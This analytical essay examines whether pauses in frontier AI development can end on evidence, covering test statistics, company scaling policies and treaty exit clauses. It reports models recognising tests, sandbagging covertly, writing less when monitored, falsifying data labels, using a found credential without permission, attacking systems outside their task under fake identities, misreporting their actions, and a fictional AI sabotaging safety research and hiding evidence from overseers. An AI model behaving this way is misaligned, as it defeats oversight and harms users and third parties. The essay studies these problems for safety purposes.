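So far the calculations have treated a test as a sample of the model's ordinary behaviour. They don't ask how often a dangerous model would get through the same test. Bayes' rule does, and it gives the probability that a model is safe after it passes:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

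Suppose observers are 80% confident before testing that a model is safe for a stated use, and that safe models pass the test 95% of the time. If unsafe models pass half the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.10), or 88%. If unsafe models pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it to only 0.76/(0.76 + 0.18), or 81%.

| How often unsafe models pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a failure |
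|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 17% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |

Passing a test that 90% of unsafe models pass gives almost no reassurance that a model is safe. The test may still be worth running, because a failure would lower the probability that the model is safe by 13 percentage points.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes on the weakest test in the table would raise the probability that the model is safe from 80% to 87%. If an unsafe model would pass all ten for the same reason, ten passes are hardly stronger evidence than one.

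This is hard to apply because nobody has a good estimate of how often unsafe models pass. Measuring that rate would require a set of models known to be unsafe. Researchers can train some deliberately, but these may not behave like a model that became unsafe by accident.

### Models that recognise tests

An unsafe model is more likely to pass a test if it can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early example in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came across an out-of-place statement during an information retrieval task and responded that it was probably a test. Littlewood and Strigini warned decades earlier that tests predict later reliability only if the test cases are representative of real use. Even representative cases won't solve the problem if the model can still distinguish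 them from real ones by some detail of the set-up.

Ordinary training can make models more aware that they are being tested. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one reinforcement learning run.

But the rate hasn't risen with every new model. In July 2026 the news site Forkast reported Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the drop was not clearly an improvement. Testers can count only the suspicions a model writes down, so a lower rate might mean that the model suspects a test less often or that it leaves more of its suspicions out of its written reasoning.

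For Astra the rate was high again. Apollo tested a near-final version in six simulated environments, and OpenAI included the results in the system card. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. (The gap between 27.7% and the earlier 43% for GPT-5.5 suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the tests and the exact version, so figures from different reports aren't really comparable.)

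Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In a simulated research task it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because the testing period was short and the rate of awareness was high.

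Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says more bluntly that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Apollo's statement was narrower, covering only the results of its own tests and not OpenAI's other evidence or the safeguards around the model. Still, Rodriguez is right that good behaviour is hard to interpret when the model detects that it is being tested.

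Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much recognising tests weakens a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe model passes every test it recognises and half of those it doesn't. If it recognised 50.6% of them, it would pass about 75% overall, and a pass would then raise the probability of safety from 80% to 83% instead of 88%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or too optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

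More realistic tests help. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI also had a model try to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

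OpenAI then checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better behaviour. Over all the tasks, Astra had about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. That is decent evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol on this kind of work, though it doesn't show that Astra was safe. In one of the remaining flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

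### Two tests that disagreed

OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran fairly similar tests of Astra and got very different results. Both gave Astra hacking exercises that were difficult or impossible to solve honestly, along with opportunities to attack something outside the exercise.

In OpenAI's version, staff planted a second copy of the answer in part of the surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on planted answers of this kind, although Astra's training did penalise cheating in general.

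AISI's version simulated an exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source software suppliers outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs, it created fake identities and contributed useful code to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500.

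OpenAI warns against concluding from its result alone that Astra doesn't attack systems outside its task, because the test covers two planted services in one kind of exercise. A clean record can bound the failure rate in the scenarios the testers sampled, but not in those they left out, even fairly similar ones.

AISI's result isn't easy to interpret either. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones by mistake.

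In another set of tests, AISI placed Astra in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for such scenarios, which include checking whether a model can distinguish tests from real use. AISI cautions that its tests cover a small range of bad behaviour and that Astra might act differently outside a simulation.

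### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers who can't trust a model's behaviour can try reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model passes a test while writing about how to fool the testers, its chain of thought reveals the deception. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release, acknowledges that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on Sol.

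Astra is much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by giving the models odd instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

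It also writes less when it is told that a monitor is reading. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and had a monitor look for signs of the attack in Astra's reasoning alone. The monitor caught every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention it. When they did, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote no reasoning at all in some of the successful attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

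AISI found that Astra can do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. On competition mathematics, Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI thinks Astra's figure may be somewhat inflated, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

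In OpenAI's defence, most of its worrying results came from tests in which staff told Astra to evade a monitor, and Astra still couldn't hide complicated reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to solve long mathematics problems secretly while doing other work, a monitor with full access detected this every time. A dangerous plan that took a lot of thought would probably leave traces, at least for now.

That defence may not hold for the next model. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra became so good at controlling its reasoning. A pause before pretraining would require the company to predict what its next model will be like, which is hard when it can't explain a change between the last two.

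### When a low score means little

Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness, since a model might deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". These results show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but they don't show that it does so without instruction.

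Measurement can go wrong without any deception. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three incompatible figures. If a developer had promised to stay paused until its model's time horizon was below some limit, the decision to restart could have depended on which figure the developer picked.

### What short tests do well

Testing is still useful, because a test can show danger much more easily than it can show safety. Although a model can hide an ability, it can't demonstrate one it lacks. OpenAI reports that during a test of Astra's ability to exploit flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Those flaws were real whether or not Astra knew it was being tested. A single result like this, which might take only an afternoon to get, can justify keeping work stopped.

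Testers can also check many security fixes directly. An engineer who has closed a route to the internet can try to use it again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company keeps a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and uses it to make sure new models resist those attacks. Checks like these fit easily into a pause of a few weeks.

However, tests mostly cover attacks that somebody has already thought of. The rule of three is little help with new ones, because attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reports that attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker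 would still get through in about one scenario in twelve.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the software being almost perfect. For AI, this would mean combining a modest claim about the model with separate claims about isolation and monitoring. If the model tries something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and its containment fails to stop one attempt in 1,000, a dangerous attempt would succeed once in 10 million tasks. But that assumes the two failures are independent, and they might well not be, because a model that tries unusually hard to get out may also be unusually good at finding holes in its containment. It is therefore easier to check each layer than to show how the layers would perform together. Whether developers can build a convincing safety case from such pieces is a separate question.

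More testing time would help with some of this. Apollo had three days with Astra, and AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would work while Astra carried out multi-step tasks. AISI was also still running follow-up experiments on whether Astra's attacks depended on its belief that the targets were fake. A pause of several weeks would give outside testers time for work like this, though it would fall far short of 300 system-years.

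Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could supply evidence that behaviour can't. If researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it had classified a situation as a test, they could discount the tests it passed after doing so, even when its written output didn't mention a test. A good account of why a model behaves well would also give observers the kind of prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini say testing alone can't provide. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a mathematical proof of software covers a description of the system, which can be wrong or incomplete. That warning would probably apply to interpretability too.

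## Why might a pause end in resumption whatever the tests show?

A developer acting in good faith can test its model, read the results carefully and still resume work whatever they show. If the test is weak enough, resuming may remain the better choice for the developer even after a bad result. The company's procedures can have the same effect, for instance if it has already announced a restart date or can rewrite a condition that it failed to meet.

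### A test that can't change the decision

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. For a test, it equals the expected loss from the best choice without the test minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the result. If the decision-maker would do the same thing after every possible result, the two losses are equal and the test has no value.

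Suppose that resuming work with an unsafe model causes a loss of 100 units, resuming with a safe one causes none, and staying paused causes a loss of 10 through lost revenue, delayed benefits and ground lost to competitors or other states. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is unsafe. Without a test, resuming has an expected loss of 5, so the developer resumes. It would stay paused only if it thought the chance that the model is unsafe was above 10%.

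Now suppose the developer has a test that catches half of unsafe models and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. The alarm goes off 7.25% of the time (2.5% from unsafe models and 4.75% from safe ones), so after an alarm the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.5/7.25, or about 34%. The expected loss from resuming is then about 34, compared with 10 from staying paused, so the developer stays paused. After a clean result the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.7%, and the developer resumes. The overall expected loss with the test is 0.0725 × 10 + 0.025 × 100, or about 3.2, which is about 1.8 less than the expected loss of 5 without it.

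If the test catches only a tenth of unsafe models and its false-alarm rate is unchanged, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 5% to 9.5%. The expected loss from resuming (9.5) is still slightly lower than the loss from staying paused (10). The developer therefore resumes whatever the test shows, so the test has no value. The pause is a rubber stamp in the strict sense, even though nobody has lied or ignored the evidence.

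An alarm matters in this example only if the test flags unsafe models slightly more than twice as often as safe ones. A developer can therefore improve a poor test by reducing its false alarms. If a test catches a tenth of unsafe models but flags only 1% of safe ones, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of danger to 34%, the same as with the much more sensitive test. A demonstrated break-in is unlikely to be a false alarm, so it can keep work stopped even if the test would miss most dangerous models.

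Developers usually have a third option, to repair something and then resume. Suppose a repair adds 3 units to the expected loss but halves the risk. With the weak test, the repair isn't worth making after a clean result, but after an alarm it cuts the expected loss from 9.5 to about 7.8. The test now has a small positive value because it affects whether the developer makes the repair, but the developer resumes in every case. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 roughly followed this pattern.

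The developer could also stay paused long enough to improve the test. Replacing the weak test with the better one is worth about 1.8, so waiting makes sense if the developer would lose less than that over the extra weeks and the better test is likely to be ready in time.

### Larger losses and larger doubts

In the next table, the chance of danger, the loss and the quality of the test vary, while the cost of staying paused remains at 10 and the false alarm rate at 5%.

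| Chance that the model is unsafe | Loss if it is | Unsafe models caught | After an alarm | After a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 50% | Stay paused | Resume | 1.78 |
| 5% | 100 | 10% | Resume | Resume | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | Stay paused | Resume | 0.45 |
| 5% | 200 | 10% | Stay paused | Resume | 0.48 |
| 20% | 100 | 50% | Stay paused | Stay paused | 0 |
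| 5% | 1,000 | 50% | Stay paused | Stay paused | 0 |

Doubling either the prior (the chance of danger before testing) or the loss makes the weak test useful, because the developer is then undecided and a little evidence could change its decision. But in the last two rows even the better test is useless, this time because work stays stopped whatever the result. With a loss of 1,000, the developer would have to be 99% sure the model is safe before resuming. It starts at 95%, so a clean result would be enough only if the test caught at least about 82% of unsafe models.

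People who disagree about the danger can all find the same weak test irrelevant to their decision. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 5% before the test would resume even after an alarm, and someone who puts it at 20% would stay paused even after a clean result. This may be part of why the test results of 2026 changed so few minds about pausing.

The developer and everyone else may also be counting different losses. The developer bears the losses from each week of a pause, but most of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on other people. If the total harm were 1,000 units and the developer bore only 100 of them, then regardless of the weak test's result, the developer would resume and everyone else would want it to stay paused.

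Nobody knows the real figures, but some public statements show roughly what a developer believes before a pause. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. He also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Six weeks of immature tests could hardly overturn those views. The results could still lead him to extend the pause by a month, since he would give up much less than by stopping for good.

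### A restart date on the calendar

Announcing a restart date can raise the cost of staying paused. Engineers may reserve computing power for that month, and managers may promise to return staff to their old teams. Suppose these plans raise the cost in the example from 10 to 15. If a test that catches 15% of unsafe models raises an alarm, the chance of danger is 13.6%. That would have been enough to keep work stopped at the old cost but isn't at the new one, so the date has changed the decision even though the evidence is the same.

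Investors can add to the pressure. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". It filed the prospectus on 26 October, more than a month before Amodei's essay, and put the disclosure among the risk factors, where it also warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that describes delay to its shareholders as a risk will probably find a second delay harder to explain than the first.

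The prospectus doesn't confirm the original November date. But like the essay, it gives only a minimum length for the delay, so Anthropic could extend the delay without breaking a promise.

### Developers that judge their own readiness

A company's rules can give the decision to the people whom delay hurts most directly. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February 2026 and requires regular Risk Reports on the company's models. Separate internal reviewers comment on each report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it.

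Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Outside review can come later still. Version 3.0 requires it only for very capable models whose public reports have significant redactions. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. The chief executive has approved the report by then. A critical review could embarrass the company or persuade it to reverse its decision, but it might well arrive after the work has restarted. Anthropic said it would try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's.

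The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The group tries to recommend further actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for a specific fault, but if nobody understands why a model behaves as it does, it could lead the group to recommend a small fix when a longer halt would be better.

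OpenAI has since added more reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This gives directors a chance to object, but "may" leaves unclear which decisions the advisory group has to see.

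A company that judges its own models won't necessarily decide to resume. OpenAI's staff judged their own work when they recommended against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and employees often know more about a model than any outsider could learn in a few weeks. But they also bear most of the losses from a delay, and they don't need the agreement of anyone who sees the matter differently.

### Ambiguous evidence and a plan to continue

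Evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous, and somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

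A company can read ambiguous test results as support for whatever it already plans to do, since nobody has either demonstrated the danger or ruled it out. Anthropic writes that in such cases it took a precautionary approach and added the safeguards, which counts against the idea that developers always read unclear results in their own favour. However, the company described the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, and stopping training for several months would be a harder test of its caution.

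A commitment to take burdensome action can also discourage people from finding that the action is due. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old policy Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive can matter even if nobody falsifies a result. Staff could ask for another experiment only when a result was worrying, and over time the company's tests would catch fewer unsafe models.

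The fictional scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how this might happen. Researchers at a company called OpenBrain suspect that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, which suggests it had been sabotaging the work, and tools for reading its internal activity show it thinking about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until they understand what is happening. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is two months behind. The chief executive then proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

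In one branch of the story, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders are too easily convinced, wrongly, that they have solved the problem.

This story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote, and it has another ending in which the company slows down. But it helps show where a review might fail. The vote is close enough that slightly stronger evidence could reverse it, so I don't think it is a rubber stamp. The later check on the fixes looks more like one, because the leaders want the warning signs to go away and, when they do, accept that as proof that the problem is fixed.

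Later in the story, a successor system works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. Anthropic's policy addresses a milder version of this possibility. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

### Repairs that answer the incident

When an incident causes a pause, fixing the immediate problem tends to become the condition for ending the pause. If a model got onto the internet, engineers find and close the route it used. The original reason for stopping is then gone, even if the incident also raised the broader question of why the model was looking for a way out.

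Most of the controls OpenAI has described since its September pause concern containment and monitoring. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, describes a central system that can halt any research job within 35 seconds. Every job that runs a model as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If the system fails, frontier research jobs stop until it recovers, so the default here is to stay stopped when information is missing.

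These substantial repairs go beyond closing one hole, but they leave the wider doubt mostly unresolved. OpenAI writes that it relies heavily on containment during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". That is a good reason to build strong containment, but it also means that a pause can end with the containment repaired and no answer on whether alignment can be fully relied on. The condition OpenAI published for ending its September pause did not require one.

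Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, thought in early September that even the narrower work was lagging. He told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". He wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI has since added controls, so his complaint about ad hoc decisions probably applies more today than the one about missing controls.

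On 28 September, in the middle of its pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. It resumed training three days after the paper was published.

### Rules that a company can relax

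A developer can also end a pause, or avoid starting one, by changing the rule that requires it. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0.

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at higher levels. A RAND report on protecting model weights, for example, described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the future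 safeguards so loosely that it could always comply, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

The pledge had never been unconditional, and Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through its earlier versions. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened it, and would have let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

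Version 3.0 still provides for delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

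The first of these commitments lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic paused under it and its tests gave alarming results. If a rival then caught up, Anthropic could choose to stay paused but would no longer have to, even though its model and the test results hadn't changed. This comes closest to a written policy of resuming regardless of the evidence, though Anthropic would reply that the rival's progress is also evidence, because it changes what a pause can achieve.

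OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability) without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

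Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The conditions limit its use, and the public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see when it is used. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because the more dangerous a rival's release is, the less OpenAI's own model would add to the total. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as the world becomes less safe. The framework also requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, so a lower requirement could let paused training restart as well as let a finished model go on sale.

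Both companies can also revise their policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way as Astra neared that level. OpenAI may remove the clause about rivals in that rewrite.

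A company can revise its tests often without weakening its standards. In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That seems reasonable, since a company would learn very little if it had to keep using an obsolete test. But the change also left outsiders without a fixed criterion for checking the company's decision.

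Williams and Freund at first disliked the loss of the pause pledge but came to view the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise that nobody will follow. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the company is in effect "grading its own homework". Anthropic has since done more than they might have expected. It paused some of its RL environments in the summer and delayed pretraining in the winter, although no general pledge obliged it to do either. But it has no rule that would oblige it to stay paused.

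### Telling a forecast from a commitment

A planned restart date may be a forecast. If engineers estimate that the security work will take six weeks, a company can reasonably plan to restart then, and the work would be hard to organise without a date. The date becomes a problem only if the company would restart on it even if the work had gone badly.

A company that treats its restart date as a forecast should move the date when it learns something new, so some of its pauses should run over. If it gave each date an 80% chance of holding, it should expect ten pauses to all end on time only about 11% of the time. With only two or three pauses, we could learn very little from restarts that happened on time.

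Anthropic has already moved one date. Judging by the passage StanislavKrym posted, the November start was a forecast that the company abandoned when it decided it wasn't ready. Moving the January date too would be much stronger evidence that it will wait until it is ready, because by then it will have used the time it asked for and each further week will be harder to justify.

Test results can also come too late to change the plan. If staff run the decisive tests a month before the planned restart, a bad result can still change it, but tests that finish the day before, or outside reviews that arrive afterwards, probably can't. A developer could show whether its tests were able to affect its decision by publishing the dates of both and recording beforehand which results would make it wait.

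If work is unfinished as the resumption date approaches, a company that treats the date as fixed will tend to shorten the list of things it has to do, by reclassifying some requirements as later improvements. If it treats the date as a forecast, it will keep the list and move the date. Outsiders can tell which it is doing only if they have seen the list, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic hasn't said how much progress would be enough.

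GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of a developer giving way to evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

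The worked example was a favourable case. The alarm was fairly clear, since the tests compared the model directly with its predecessor. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to use the same base model for further RL. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. It would be more telling if a developer kept its largest training run stopped after an ambiguous result, while a competitor was about to overtake it.

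## What conditions could end a pause?

Evidence can prolong a pause only if someone decides three things before it starts: what must be shown before work resumes, who judges whether it has been shown, and what happens if it hasn't. Most proposals for pausing AI cover the first, if only vaguely, but they cover the other two much less consistently.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the fullest treatment of the subject. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap would last for years, and it would be a slowdown more than a pause, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models. But the signatories would eventually have the same problem as a company that has stopped a training run, because they would need to know whether they could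 safely raise the limit.

### How treaties end

Finke looked at how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment can end. None names a condition that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set dates and let unhappy members leave. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for 15 years with a possible extension of five. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any member end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason, which Japan eventually did.

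Exit clauses like these have led to disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid.

The ozone agreements come closest to what AI would need. In 1985, governments didn't yet know which limits to set, so they committed to research in the Vienna Convention. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. No state has withdrawn from either agreement.

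So critics who demand exit criteria for AI pauses are asking for something that none of these treaties contains. This only partly excuses the companies. A treaty against biological weapons does not need exit criteria because nobody plans to resume making the weapons, whereas almost everyone who pauses AI development says they intend to restart it.

### Seven ways to lift a limit

Finke thinks a condition for relaxing the limits should have four properties. It should accurately track whether the danger has been dealt with, even while companies try to satisfy its letter and opponents of AI try to keep the limits in place. It should be verifiable, so that the parties can't reasonably dispute whether someone has met it. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving governments a plausible way out if their assessment changes, and it should preferably have a successful precedent. If governments fear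 AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke thinks accuracy should come first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

The paper grades seven kinds of condition against these properties. The grades are rough personal judgments.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
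| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed end date does badly on accuracy because developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare to expand, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. The same problem applies to brief pauses.

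Incidents are easy to count, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. A year without incidents under the limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without them. A "medium" rating for accuracy therefore seems too high.

Only preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke calls measuring it an open problem and sketches several possible approaches. Governments could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. But some governments might refuse to be bound by the estimate because they cared more about unemployment than the experts did, or were more willing to take risks. The council could instead rule on narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a published list of technical problems, similar to the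 Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Or the condition could require researchers to take a model above some level of ability and fully explain its outputs from its internal workings. Finke doesn't recommend any particular approach and warns that none would be enough alone.

### Five years to write the conditions

Since nobody can yet specify the right condition, Finke recommends assigning the task to a new organisation. The limits would apply from the start of a five-year agreement. During those five years, the organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval, subject to the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

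The proposal's weak point is that the limits would seem to lapse if the states can't agree on either the conditions or an extension, because the agreement is supposed to end after five years. A state that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Finke wants the states to approve the conditions so that the organisation can't impose rules that are much too strict or too lax, but the paper mentions a variation in which a subset of the signatories could approve them, which would remove the single-state veto.

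Any signatory could also leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke included the clause in case a state outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would omit it if there were no such state. But the clause would let a government end its pause within months even if nobody had met any safety condition.

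On the evidence, this mostly postpones an answer to the rubber-stamp charge. The organisation would have five more years of research, including data on how safety work fares under the limits, but it might still find that nobody can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The missing grade for accuracy in the table is close to an admission of this. The arrangement does better on procedure. Hahn called a pause without exit criteria "merely a deferral", and this would still be a deferral, but with a named author, a deadline and a list of subjects to cover.

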